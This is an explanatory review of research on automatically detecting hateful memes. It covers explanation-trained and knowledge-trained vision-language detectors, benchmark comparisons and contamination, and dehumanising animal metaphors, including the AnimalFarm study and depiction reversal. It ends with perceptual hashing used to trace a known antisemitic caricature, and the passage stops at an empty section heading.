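Here p is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. With two answers, H is 0.69 if the model is split evenly between them and close to 0 if it is almost certain. A correct verdict earns the full bonus if H is below 0.1, when the model is more than about 98% sure, and no bonus if H is above 0.5, when it is less than about 80% sure. For a wrong verdict, the model loses a little if it was confident and earns the bonus if it was unsure. The rationale is that a good explanation should make the answer clear, and that a model should be unsure about memes it is likely to get wrong.

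With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a macro F1 of 74.5% on Hateful Memes. Adding the policy manual raised it to 75.8%, asking the detailed questions first raised it to 78.4%, and the confidence bonus raised it to 81.1%. The system scored 82.3% on MAMI and 78.7% on PrideMM, a dataset of memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

The explanations improved less convincingly. Three annotators rated, from 0 to 4, how much each explanation helped them understand why a meme was hateful or harmless. ExPO-HM averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Even with this gain, a moderator would still find many of the explanations only moderately useful.

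### Learning the background first

ProKDA, which Xu and colleagues published in September 2026, separates the learning of background knowledge from the learning of verdicts. It has four stages:

1. **Knowledge gathering.** GPT-4o receives a training meme along with its label and the group it attacks, and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. A second GPT-4o agent uses the results to write down what the text conveys, what the picture conveys and what they mean together.
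2. **Knowledge learning.** Qwen2.5-VL learns to produce this background and the label when it sees the meme.
3. **Detection learning.** The same model learns to answer only yes or no.
4. **Preference training.** The researchers run the model on all the training memes and pick out those where it gives its own answer a low probability, below 60% for the larger model or 80% for the smaller one. For each of these memes, they train it to prefer the correct answer to the opposite one. A frozen copy of the model serves as the reference, so the training measures how far the preference has shifted.

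The finished detector receives a new meme and the question "Is it hateful?", and answers from what it learned in training, without consulting Wikipedia. A meme about last week's news may therefore depend on facts missing from the detector's training data. The gathering stage, as it stands, could not run on new memes because it requires the label as input.

The table shows the accuracy of ProKDA and simpler versions of the same models. "3B" and "7B" stand for 3 and 7 billion parameters.

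| Detector | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B, zero-shot | 63.1% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| 3B, trained to explain first | 67.0% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
| 3B, trained to answer directly | 72.2% | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| 3B, ProKDA | 80.2% | 78.7% | 75.7% |
| 7B, zero-shot | 63.4% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| 7B, trained to explain first | 72.0% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 7B, trained to answer directly | 75.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
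| 7B, ProKDA | 83.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

The larger ProKDA model scores best on all three datasets in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Its lead over ExPO-HM in macro F1 is 2.3 points on Hateful Memes, 1.6 on PrideMM and 0.8 on MAMI. The MAMI lead amounts to about eight memes out of 1,000 and could easily be chance.

On Hateful Memes, the smaller ProKDA model does much better than direct training, but on the other two datasets it gains little more than a point. Among systems of its size, Xu and colleagues compare it only with their own simpler versions. ExPO-HM's 3B model had a macro F1 of 80.7% on MAMI, ahead of ProKDA's 78.1%, but was well behind on Hateful Memes.

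Background knowledge accounts for only part of ProKDA's gain. For the 3B model on Hateful Memes, adding the knowledge stage, which uses Wikipedia, to direct training raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.5%. Adding the preference stage instead, which gives the model extra practice on difficult memes without background knowledge, raised it to 76.2%. Adding both stages raised it to 80.2%.

Most of the memes that ProKDA still gets wrong don't name their target. One shows two people in a kitchen with a caption about vegetable soup. The people appear to have intellectual disabilities, and the joke is that they are the vegetables. The detector described an ordinary cooking scene. To catch the insult, it needed to recognise the apparent disabilities, which the caption doesn't mention, and connect them with the insulting second meaning of "vegetable".

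### Does it help to explain first?

Xu and colleagues found that their detector was less accurate when they trained it to write an explanation before its verdict than when they trained it to answer directly. On Hateful Memes, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 67.0%. The 7B model lost 3.6 points, and the explanations also reduced accuracy on MAMI and PrideMM.

They attribute this to the two tasks interfering with each other. That is plausible because ordinary fine-tuning, as Kmainasi and colleagues note, gives every word of the target answer the same weight. If the answer is a hundred words of background followed by a one-word verdict, most of the training goes into reproducing the background. An explanation can also do harm more directly, because if it misidentifies the meme's target in its first sentence, the model will probably base its verdict on that mistake.

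ExPO-HM reports a similar problem but draws a different conclusion. After training on labels alone, its 3B model had a macro F1 of 71.9% when it answered directly and only 62.3% when it had to explain first. Training it to imitate explanations that had led to correct verdicts worked even less well. With ExPO-HM's training, it explained first and scored 74.7%. The 7B model trained on labels alone scored 75.0% when it answered directly and 74.5% when it explained first, compared with 81.1% after ExPO-HM's training. Explaining first can therefore lower accuracy, but it need not when the training rewards explanations that lead to correct verdicts.

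ExPO-HM learned from a policy manual and detailed labels, and ProKDA from background articles, so ProKDA's higher scores do not show that a detector should answer without explaining. Both systems learned more about each meme than whether it was hateful, and both beat models that had only yes-or-no labels. ProKDA's model also went through several rounds of training, while its direct-answer competitor had one, which may explain some of the difference.

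Whether a detector explains a meme before judging it affects what a moderator can do with the explanation. ExPO-HM writes its explanation before the verdict, so the explanation can influence the decision. ProKDA explains a meme in response to a separate question, so its explanation plays no part in the yes-or-no answer, though human judges rated its explanations well above those of the untrained model. Even an explanation that comes first may leave out what determined the verdict.

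### How close are detectors to human accuracy?

Hateful Memes has more than one test set, and researchers don't all report the same measure, so a detector's score may not be directly comparable with the annotators' 84.7%.

| Detector | Reported score | Test memes | Share hateful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trained annotators, 2020 | 84.7% accuracy | 1,000 | 50% |
| ProKDA, 7B | 83.5% accuracy | 1,000 | 50% |
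| ExPO-HM, 7B | 81.1% macro F1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| RA-HMD, retested by ExPO-HM's developers | 80.2% macro F1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | 82.0% accuracy | 2,000 | 37.5% |

ExPO-HM was tested on the "seen" test set, which matches the original one that the annotators labelled. Xu and colleagues almost certainly used the same set, since theirs has the same size and balance. On a test set that is half hateful, macro F1 cannot exceed accuracy, so ExPO-HM's accuracy was at least 81.1%.

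Kmainasi and colleagues tested their detector, another vision-language model trained to explain before giving a verdict, on the "unseen" set from the end of Facebook's competition. It was 82.0% accurate. That result cannot be ranked against those of the annotators or ProKDA, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 62.5% accurate on the unseen set and 50% accurate on the other set. Xu and colleagues nevertheless put an earlier result from the same project, apparently on the same unseen set, in a table beside their own.

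ProKDA, the best detector, scores 1.2 points below the trained annotators. With 1,000 test memes, chance could move its score by more than two points in either direction, so it is about as good as the annotators on this test, whereas in 2020 the gap was 15 points.

That does not make it as good as people at recognising hate. ProKDA learned from 8,500 memes that the same project had built and labelled, so it could easily have learned patterns specific to that dataset. The annotators relied on a definition and general knowledge, which they could apply equally well to memes from other sources.

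A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. Kmainasi and colleagues built a detector that was 82.0% accurate. It found 72.9% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. They then trained it further on unlabelled memes, using the majority of its own answers for each meme as the label. Its accuracy barely changed, falling to 81.8%, but it now found only 64.4% of the hateful memes.

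### Could the models have seen the test?

Facebook released the dataset in 2020, and large models are trained on material from the internet. If that material included the test memes and their labels, a model could score well by memorising them, a problem researchers call contamination. There has been plenty of opportunity for this. For instance, earlier work by Kmainasi and colleagues added written explanations to the unseen splits and put the result on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing datasets and models.

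The companies that train these models don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders cannot rule out contamination. But the models score only around 70% zero-shot and do no better than chance on pairs of confounders, which suggests that they have not memorised the labels on a large scale.

A second comparison supports this. Saha and colleagues built a new test, MuPHI, by overlaying captions on AI-generated pictures, so its images could not have been circulating since 2020. GPT-5.5 had a macro F1 of 81.1% on MuPHI, about nine points higher than on Hateful Memes, whereas contamination should have made the Hateful Memes score higher. The comparison is imperfect because MuPHI deliberately excludes memes that depend on outside knowledge, which probably makes it easier.

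Fine-tuned detectors are harder to judge, because a model already trained on the pictures, even without labels, might learn the task faster. Any such advantage would be the same for all detectors built on that model, so the comparison between ProKDA and direct training of Qwen2.5-VL is fairly reliable, but the comparison with human annotators is less so. A better test would use memes made after the model's training ended.

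### What happens on memes from another dataset

The scores above come from detectors trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset. Mei and colleagues also tested RA-HMD on datasets it had not been trained on, including HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19 labelled for harm.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, vote by labelled neighbours | Accuracy after training on the tested dataset |
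|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful Memes | HarMeme | 52.2% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| HarMeme | Hateful Memes | 55.4% | 69.3% | 82.1% |

The classifier was nearly useless on the other dataset. Voting among neighbours recovered much of the lost performance, the first clear benefit of looking them up. But the neighbours came from the new dataset's training split, so people had already labelled a large number of memes of the new kind. The method avoids retraining the model but still requires that labelling.

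Some of the failure also arises because the datasets define their labels differently. A meme that mocks a politician's response to COVID-19 may be harmful under HarMeme's rules but acceptable under Facebook's. A detector that applied Facebook's definition perfectly would therefore still misclassify some HarMeme memes. The labelled neighbours show the system both what the new memes look like and what the new dataset's annotators meant by "harmful".

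Saha and colleagues found similar losses with other detectors. After training on COVID-19 memes, Pro-Cap, an older system that feeds automatically written descriptions of the picture to a classifier, had a macro F1 of 80.8% on those memes and 47.3% on Hateful Memes. They then tried to train models to reason in a way that would carry over to other datasets. A second language model rewarded each explanation for identifying what was in the picture and the text, connecting the two, and reaching a verdict that followed logically.

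They tried this on three vision-language models. When the training memes came from MuPHI or from collections of COVID-19 or political memes, macro F1 on the other datasets improved in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. The gain is consistent but small compared with a loss of 30 points.

Training on Hateful Memes had the opposite effect. The models improved by 8.9 points on Hateful Memes itself but got worse in seven of nine tests on other datasets. Saha and colleagues suspect that the dataset's labels are the cause. Earlier researchers had found some of them inconsistent, and a model trained to produce reasoning that supports the given label will also learn to produce reasoning that supports wrong ones. Relabelling the memes and repeating the training would test this explanation.

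## Can detectors recognise people portrayed as animals or vermin?

Comparisons with animals are rare in Facebook's dataset, so ProKDA's high overall score does not show that it recognises them. Researchers first learned to measure such comparisons in text.

### Measuring the metaphor in text

Mendelsohn and colleagues studied how closely the *New York Times* associated gay people with vermin between 1986 and 2015. A newspaper can suggest this association without naming an animal, for example by writing that people "scurry" rather than "hurry". Searching for animal names would miss such hints, so the researchers compared the contexts in which words appeared.

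They used word2vec, a program that gives each word an embedding based on the words that tend to appear around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the embeddings of "vermin", "rats", "mice", "cockroaches", "termites" and several similar words to get a single "vermin" vector. They left out the singulars "mouse" and "flea", which the newspaper used more often in other senses. They then calculated how close the name of a group, such as "gay", lay to this vector:

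similarity = (g · v) / (|g| × |v|)

Here g is the embedding of the group's name and v is the vermin vector. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

"Homosexual" was closer to vermin than "gay" was, and both were closer than "American". "Gay" moved away from vermin over the thirty years, while "homosexual" showed no clear change. These associations were almost entirely indirect. Of 93,977 paragraphs about LGBTQ people, only three openly mentioned the comparison with vermin, all to criticise it.

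To check the measure, the researchers selected 120 paragraphs, half very close to the vermin vector and half very far from it. Crowd workers rated how much the author, or somebody quoted or described in the paragraph, regarded gay people as vermin-like. They gave the close paragraphs more dehumanising ratings, so the measure picks up something that readers notice. But the difference was largest for people the newspaper described and smallest for the authors, so an article that reports somebody else's bigotry can also get a high score.

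The method also gives each word a single embedding for a whole year of the newspaper, so it cannot judge one post. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, adapted the idea to individual tweets about immigration. They chose seven source domains, the kinds of thing that a metaphor can draw on: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. Their system scores each tweet for each domain as follows:

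1. A language model picks out the metaphorical expressions and assigns each one to a domain. In "they are flooding into our country", it should assign "flooding" to water.
2. The system divides the number of expressions from a domain by the logarithm of the tweet's length in words plus one. The example has one water expression in six words, so it gets 1 / ln 7, or 0.51.
3. A second model turns the whole tweet into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of sentences that use the same metaphor, such as "they flood in".
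4. The system adds the two numbers.

The third step can detect a tweet that implies a metaphor without using an obvious word for it. The researchers wrote 104 example sentences to compare tweets with, because using the word "water" alone favoured tweets about literal water, such as those about migrants crossing the sea.

About eight people judged each of 1,600 tweets, and the share who saw a metaphor served as the correct answer. The judges often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32. The two researchers reached 0.67 on a sample of 80 tweets.

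This disagreement affects the system's measured performance. If a tweet counts as metaphorical when at least 30% of its judges saw a metaphor, the version with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo has an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 without the third step. With an 80% threshold, its AUROC is 0.86, so the system is much better at finding metaphors that nearly everybody recognises. Performance also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Adding definitions to the prompt helped GPT-4-Turbo but reduced the AUROC of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, from 0.66 to 0.51, which is close to guessing.

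### A metaphor is not yet an attack

Mendelsohn and Budak ran their system on 400,000 American tweets. Conservative authors scored higher than liberal ones for all seven metaphor domains, but the gap was smallest for animals, vermin and parasites. More extreme liberals used these three metaphors more than moderate liberals did.

The researchers then read the highest-scoring liberal tweets to find out why. Some users had adopted a common metaphor, such as a "wave" of migrants. Others used animal comparisons sympathetically, complaining that the authorities hunted and caged immigrants like animals. Some quoted conservative politicians' references to "rats" and an "infestation" to condemn them, and some used similar insults against their opponents, calling Melania Trump a "tick". A detector that treated every vermin metaphor as hate would also flag tweets condemning that language.

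The source domain is also too broad to show what a metaphor implies. In *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026) point out that "flood" and "tide" both compare immigration to water, but "flood" implies that it fills a country and has to be stopped, while "tide" implies that it is natural and can be beneficial. In their analysis, conservatives preferred expressions that suggested a loss of control, while liberals chose expressions that were neutral or presented immigrants as victims.

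Language models can also find too many metaphors. Otmakhova and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 on ordinary English text in which 22% of the tested words were metaphorical. The models had F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.33, compared with 0.77 for the researchers' own much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task. Few of the metaphors would have portrayed people as animals, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well the models detect dehumanising ones.

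A language model may recognise that a text is hateful but not that it is dehumanising. *Beyond Hate Speech* (2024) found that models confuse dehumanisation with insults, hostility and threats. This confusion is a problem for researchers who want to count dehumanising posts, or for a platform that treats them as more serious. It matters less when a platform is only deciding whether to remove a post, since insults, hostility and threats can also break the rules.

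### What a picture changes

Some detectors of metaphor in text, including the one by Otmakhova and colleagues, look for a clash between a word's literal meaning and its context. "Flood" clashes with "immigrants" because people are not a liquid. A picture of a rat has no such clash because it looks like an ordinary rat, and a viewer sees a metaphor only by working out that the rat stands for somebody.

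Pictures also lack the grammar to state who is being compared with what, as the sentence "they are apes" does. A meme might just place a photograph of a Black footballer beside one of a chimpanzee with the same expression. The same layout with a cat would usually be an affectionate joke, and people share many memes like that. The two memes differ in meaning only because of the history of comparing Black people to apes, which neither photograph shows.

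Polli considers knowledge of that history part of the intercultural skill needed to understand simianisation. Polli's analysis is qualitative, using methods from the study of images and political language. It explains what a detector would need to account for but does not measure how often detectors succeed.

Software can easily recognise an animal in a meme, but the animal's presence is a poor sign that the meme is hateful. Kiela and colleagues ran object-recognition software on the pictures in the Hateful Memes dataset. It found about 7 dogs per 100 memes that were hateful only through the combination of picture and text. It found 12 per 100 in the harmless versions made by changing the text, and 8 per 100 in those made by changing the picture. Sheep were also at least as common in the harmless versions. These figures partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset, but pets and farm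 animals are common in harmless memes elsewhere too.

Detectors may work better when given information about a meme's metaphor as well as its picture and caption. *MetaOff-Meme*, a dataset of memes with detailed metaphor labels, reports that this information improves the detection of offensive memes, though the gain may not extend to hateful ones.

### Dehumanisation as a type of attack

A detector could also learn to identify dehumanisation from examples labelled as dehumanising. The fifth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) ran a competition on this in 2021, with more detailed labels for Facebook's memes, but only three teams entered. *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tasks, which were to identify the protected characteristic under attack and the type of attack.

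A detector could score fairly well on the "dehumanising" type by recognising jokes about women and dishwashers, even if it couldn't recognise animal metaphors. The type also covers comparisons with objects, which are more common in Facebook's dataset than comparisons with animals.

Only about ten memes in the development set compare people to animals. If a detector found seven of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so testing detectors usefully on animal metaphors requires a dataset built for the purpose.

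### Finding out who is under attack

To recognise a dehumanising metaphor, a detector must identify its target, but it can label a meme correctly without doing so. In *HarmTrace*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to identify the target. They combined 10,662 memes from Hateful Memes, MAMI, PrideMM and a collection about COVID-19, of which 4,418 were harmful. For each harmful meme, a model had to give the target's broad category, the specific target, the words that refer to it and the part of the picture that shows it. If the caption or picture did not refer to the target, the model had to leave the corresponding field empty.

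A record counted as correct only if the verdict and all four fields were right, allowing for small differences in wording and in the position of the box drawn on the picture.

| Model | Correct verdict, all memes | Correct specific target, harmful memes | Complete record, harmful memes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.9% | 60.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 73.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without extra training | 73.8% | 46.4% | 17.6% |
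| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with ExPO-HM's method | 78.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with HarmTrace | 80.2% | 68.7% | 52.5% |

The gap between the first and last columns exaggerates how often a model gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. The first column includes harmless memes, which have no target to find. The last column covers only harmful memes, where a model fails if it misses the harm or draws the box inaccurately. The middle column is more informative for metaphors. Gemini 3 Flash named the wrong target, or none, in about a quarter of harmful memes, and GPT-5.2 did so in about two fifths.

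The HarmTrace training method gives more weight to the target. In the first phase, the model learns to imitate correct answers, and the words that name the target count ten times as much as other words. In the second, the model writes eight answers for each meme and receives separate rewards for the verdict and the target, so a wrong target lowers the score even when the verdict is correct.

Li and colleagues also changed how the model learns when all its answers are poor. As in ExPO-HM's training, an answer counts as good only if it scores above its group's average. Suppose four answers give the right verdict, but each scores only 0.2 out of 1 for the target. None is above average, so the model learns nothing about the target. HarmTrace includes an imaginary perfect answer in the average, which raises it to 0.36. All four answers are now below average, and training makes them less likely.

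The result is a real improvement in complete records, although Gemini 3 Flash still names the specific target more often. Gemini may have had a small advantage because it was one of the three models that wrote the suggestions the annotators started from.

The record has no field for what a metaphor compares the target to. A correct record for the cartoon of rats climbing out of a boat would name immigrants as the target, but a model could guess "immigrants" from the boat alone, without noticing that the rats make the cartoon dehumanising.

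### Racist scenes with animal characters

The most direct evidence on animal characters comes from *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), although its test images are AI-generated, not memes that people had shared. The researchers started with 65 racist scenes that mocked or degraded Asian, Black, Jewish or Muslim people. They described 35 from images on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board and took the other 30 from Wikimedia Commons, a public image archive. They left out images that relied mainly on text.

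They then replaced the people in each scene with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu, a toothy collectible toy. Image generators produced a picture for 92.1% of 14,250 planned requests, and annotators judged 95.9% of those pictures hateful.

Chu and colleagues selected 4,370 of the hateful images to test detectors. The annotators had seen the human version of each scene before judging the animal one, an advantage the detectors did not have. Some of the images might not seem hateful to an ordinary viewer without that comparison.

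The table shows each detector's recall. Q16 is a classifier built on CLIP embeddings, and LlavaGuard is an open vision-language model trained to recognise unsafe images. The middle column covers pictures made by replacing the people in the 30 Wikimedia originals.

| Detector | 30 originals with people | Edited versions with characters | All 4,370 images with characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
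| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.5 caught all 30 originals but missed almost a quarter of the edited versions. The other detectors' recall fell by between 14 and 35 percentage points. Thirty pictures are too few for a precise comparison, and Chu and colleagues advise against comparing recall across different sets of images. But replacing the people clearly made the hate harder to detect. The edited pictures show the same scenes, annotators confirmed that they were still hateful, and all five detectors did worse on them.

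Two commercial moderation services, from OpenAI and Amazon, flagged none of the 30 originals, so the researchers left them out of the main test.

The choice of character affected the weaker detectors most. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 34% of the images with cats, 52% of those with pigs and 53% of those with Labubu. Chu and colleagues suggest that Labubu's more human appearance makes the stereotypes easier to recognise. Pigs may make detection easier because people often use them as an insult. GPT-5.5's detection rate varied much less, from 69% for foxes to 78% for Labubu.

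Of the images, 18.4% were caught by all five detectors and 10.4% by none. Combining the detectors would therefore still miss about one image in ten, and would probably produce more false positives.

### Do detectors rely on human faces?

Chu and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in the two open detectors, Q16 and LlavaGuard. For Q16, they chose pairs of pictures in which the detector flagged the human version but missed the animal one. They then mapped which parts of each picture contributed most to the score.

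Facial features that racist caricatures exaggerate, such as lips and eyes, were among the important parts of the human versions. They were still visible in the animal versions but contributed much less. One anti-Asian caricature's hate score fell from 0.73 to 0.34 when a cat replaced the person.

A test of LlavaGuard divided each image into 64 squares, covered one square at a time with a grey patch and measured how the probability of "hateful" changed. If covering a square lowered the probability, the detector had been using something in that square as evidence of hate. Covering parts of the face lowered the probability for a caricature of a person with exaggerated lips, but made little difference or raised it for the matching cat, which had the same lips.

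This suggests that the detectors depend on human faces. Chu and colleagues picked the Q16 pairs because the detector had failed on them, so the pairs do not show how common the problem is. They did not do the same analysis for GPT-5.5, Gemini or Claude, which may fail for other reasons. They conclude only that reliance on human cues "may contribute" to the errors.

An image's embedding seems to retain this information. Chu and colleagues tested which parts of a racist cat picture CLIP associated with particular words. "Watermelon", which refers to a racist stereotype about Black Americans, matched the watermelon, and "hateful content" also produced a clear response. However, "thick lips" and "cute animal" matched neighbouring parts of the cat's face. A classifier that uses CLIP may therefore receive evidence of a racist caricature and of a cute animal from almost the same part of the image.

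Another possible explanation is that the models detect the stereotype but do not connect it with a group of people. Rules about hate speech protect people, so a model that takes a picture of cats literally may not apply them. Chu and colleagues found some support for this with a new prompt that described what visual hate can look like and asked the models to consider whether the scene would be hateful with people in it. On a slightly smaller set of images, recall rose from 67% to 81% for Gemini, from 43% to 62% for Claude Haiku, from 29% to 64% for LlavaGuard, and only from 76% to 79% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gains could come from the longer description of hate rather than the question about people.

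### Turning the animals back into people

Chu and colleagues went further with a method they call depiction reversal, which uses Gemini 3.1 Flash for all three of its steps:

1. The model describes the picture, including the setting, clothing, objects, actions and any text. It concentrates on the scene and not on the species of the characters.
2. The model rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, keeping everything else the same.
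3. The model reads the new description, without the picture, and decides whether the scene is hateful.

They tested this on 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless images and compared it with other ways of using the same model.

| How Gemini 3.1 Flash judged the image | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the picture | 66.9% | 0.80 |
| From the picture, after imagining people in it | 81.4% | 0.90 |
| From a description | 69.2% | 0.80 |
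| From a description rewritten with people | 92.7% | 0.96 |

Describing the picture made little difference by itself. Almost all of the improvement came from rewriting the description to replace the animals with people, which added 23.5 percentage points to recall. This also worked better than asking the model to imagine people while showing it the animals, perhaps because the rewritten description makes the model less likely to rely on the literal picture.

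The rewriting also reduced false positives. The full method wrongly flagged 3 of the 3,650 harmless images. Without the rewriting, it wrongly flagged about 170, a figure calculated from the reported recall and F1.

Depiction reversal still missed 255 hateful images. In some cases, the first description left out a small object or background text that made the scene racist, and in others the rewriting lost the original meaning. The last step does not receive the image, so it cannot correct either mistake.

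The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open vision-language model, to do all three steps in a single answer. They first trained it on worked examples that Gemini wrote from the human annotators' labels and explanations, which gave a recall of 85.3%. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model mainly for correct verdicts and less for following the steps and naming the group under attack. This raised recall to 97.2% and F1 to 0.98, the best result in the study. The scores imply roughly 50 false positives, which is still few but more than depiction reversal produced.

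Chu and colleagues trained the model on only 1,338 images. They put all the pictures of a scene in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not rely on memorised scenes. They also left every picture of Labubu out of the training data, and the model still caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures in the test.

However, the 97.2% was measured on images similar to the training data. The 3,495 hateful test images come from only 52 scenes, which the researchers collected and restaged in the same way as the training scenes. The harmless images came from a separate process, so the model may also have learned differences between the two sets other than hatefulness. Detectors that did well on one collection of memes have often done badly on another, and Chu and colleagues did not test this detector on memes that people had made.

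### Where the scene is hateful and where the animal is

Depiction reversal should work when the scene would still be hateful with people in place of the animals, but it may fail when the insult is the choice of animal. Two invented memes illustrate the difference.

| Stage | Cats at an auction | Rats on a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Meme | Cats in chains stand on a platform while foxes bid for them. Caption: "bring back the good old days" | Rats climb out of a boat. Caption: "the new neighbours are here" |
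| Description | Chained figures stand on a platform while others bid for them | Figures climb out of a boat |
| Rewritten with people | People in chains stand on a platform while other people bid for them | People climb out of a boat |
| Likely verdict | Hateful, because the caption celebrates slavery | Harmless, because the caption welcomes new arrivals |

The first meme uses cats to disguise a slave auction. The rewriting replaces the cats with people and changes nothing else. The meaning of the chains and the bidding is then obvious, and the caption becomes an endorsement of slavery.

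In the second, the attack lies in drawing people as rats. Rewriting the rats as people removes everything the comparison with vermin implies and leaves a friendly cartoon about immigration. The first step makes this loss more likely because it instructs the model to concentrate on the scene rather than the species. A careful description might still preserve some of the insult, for instance by mentioning that the figures swarm or carry filth, but a plain drawing of rats would have few such details to describe.

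The same problem arises with simianisation. Suppose a meme shows a Black politician beside a chimpanzee with the caption "separated at birth". If the rewriting turns the chimpanzee into a person, the meme becomes a remark about two people who look alike.

Chu and colleagues did not test rats or apes, so their results cannot show how often this would happen. They also chose only scenes that were already hateful with people in them, so putting the people back was always likely to help. Depiction reversal caught 94.3% of the hateful images with pigs, its best result for any character, but the same scenes were hateful with rabbits, so this does not show that the method can recognise "pig" as an insult.

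One possible remedy is to judge both versions and flag a meme if either is hateful. For the original, the detector would need to be asked directly whether the animal stands for a group of people and what the choice of animal implies about them. A test would need memes that differ only in the species shown, such as the same boat with rats, ducks or people. The duck version would probably be harmless, so a detector that flagged it too would be reacting to the subject of immigration rather than the metaphor.

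Such a test would also need more difficult harmless images than Chu and colleagues used. Most of theirs came from 100 everyday, positive or neutral scenes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed and people checked. The other 450 were harmless pictures of the same characters from the web. Depiction reversal produced only 3 false positives on these images, so it rarely mistakes ordinary pictures of animals for hate, but this result doesn't show how well it handles satire. An anti-racist cartoonist might draw the same auction of chained cats to condemn people who are nostalgic for slavery. Replacing the cats with people would make the slavery just as obvious, but the detector would still have to work out whether the cartoonist was endorsing or condemning it.

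## How are racist caricatures found when they are redrawn and reused?

Depiction reversal and most of the other detectors discussed so far classify each new picture on its own. But many racist caricatures are copies or reworkings of drawings long recognised as hateful, so a platform can also compare new pictures with known ones. Researchers have traced both the history and the spread of one example, the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish man.

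### One drawing, many versions

The historian Uffa Jensen traces the caricature's origins in a chapter of *Imagery of Hate Online* (Becker, Scheiber and Jensen, 2025). The cartoonist Nick Bougas almost certainly drew it under the pseudonym "A. Wyatt Mann". It appeared in 1992 in *WAR*, a newsletter run by the American neo-Nazi Tom Metzger, next to an equally vicious caricature of a Black man. The cartoon compared both men to rats and vermin.

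By 2001, the Jewish figure was circulating alone, in an advertisement in the newsletter and on an antisemitic website. Cropping had removed the comparison with vermin, so a detector that looked for animals or hateful words would now find neither.

Jensen sorts the drawing's features into three groups. The beard and skullcap identify the man as a religious Jew. His hand-rubbing suggests greed or scheming. The third group is his distorted body, with a hooked nose, puffy lips, large bad teeth, piercing eyes and a hunched back. Jensen considers these bodily features the most problematic because they make the supposed bad character look inborn. The beard and skullcap are harmless in themselves, and a detector that relied on them would flag photographs of religious Jews.

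People first used the drawing mainly as a reaction image, posted in reply to others. As a joke, the poster played a Jew gloating over the gentiles he had fooled. Later, people also used it to allege Jewish conspiracies. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) found 4chan users posting it to claim that Jews were "behind this attack", meaning the American missile strike on Syria in April 2017.

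Users also combined the caricature with popular memes, including Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that originally had no political meaning. Such hybrids may be especially hard to judge from scratch, because Chu and colleagues found that exaggerated facial features had much less effect on two detectors when they were on an animal's face.

### Comparing short codes

Perceptual hashing reduces an image to a short code, called a hash, so that images that look alike get similar codes. A common version works as follows:

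1. The software shrinks the image to a small grey square, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. It describes the square as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture.
3. It keeps 64 of the broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each one that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The software compares two images by counting the positions at which their codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, the eight-bit codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2.

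Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, give the codes of three pictures of a smirking Pepe in a Nazi officer's cap. They write each 64-bit code as 16 characters, and each character stands for four bits. The first two codes are 55352b0b8d8b5b53 and 55952b0bb58b5353, which differ in four characters:

| Character | First picture | Second picture | Differing bits |
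|---|---|---|---:|
| 3rd | 3 (0011) | 9 (1001) | 2 |
| 9th | 8 (1000) | b (1011) | 2 |
| 10th | d (1101) | 5 (0101) | 1 |
| 14th | b (1011) | 3 (0011) | 1 |

The distance is 6. Zannettou and colleagues treat images as matching if their codes differ in at most 8 of the 64 bits, so these two match. The third picture's code, 55952b2b9da58a53, differs from each of the others in 12 bits. It is still in the same group because the method links pictures in chains. If picture A matches B and B matches C, all three can end up together even if A and C don't match.

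A perceptual hash can usually still match an image after resizing, recompression or small edits. It is much less reliable when someone mirrors the picture, crops it heavily or redraws it in a new pose, because these change the broad pattern of light and dark.

### Tracking the caricature across platforms

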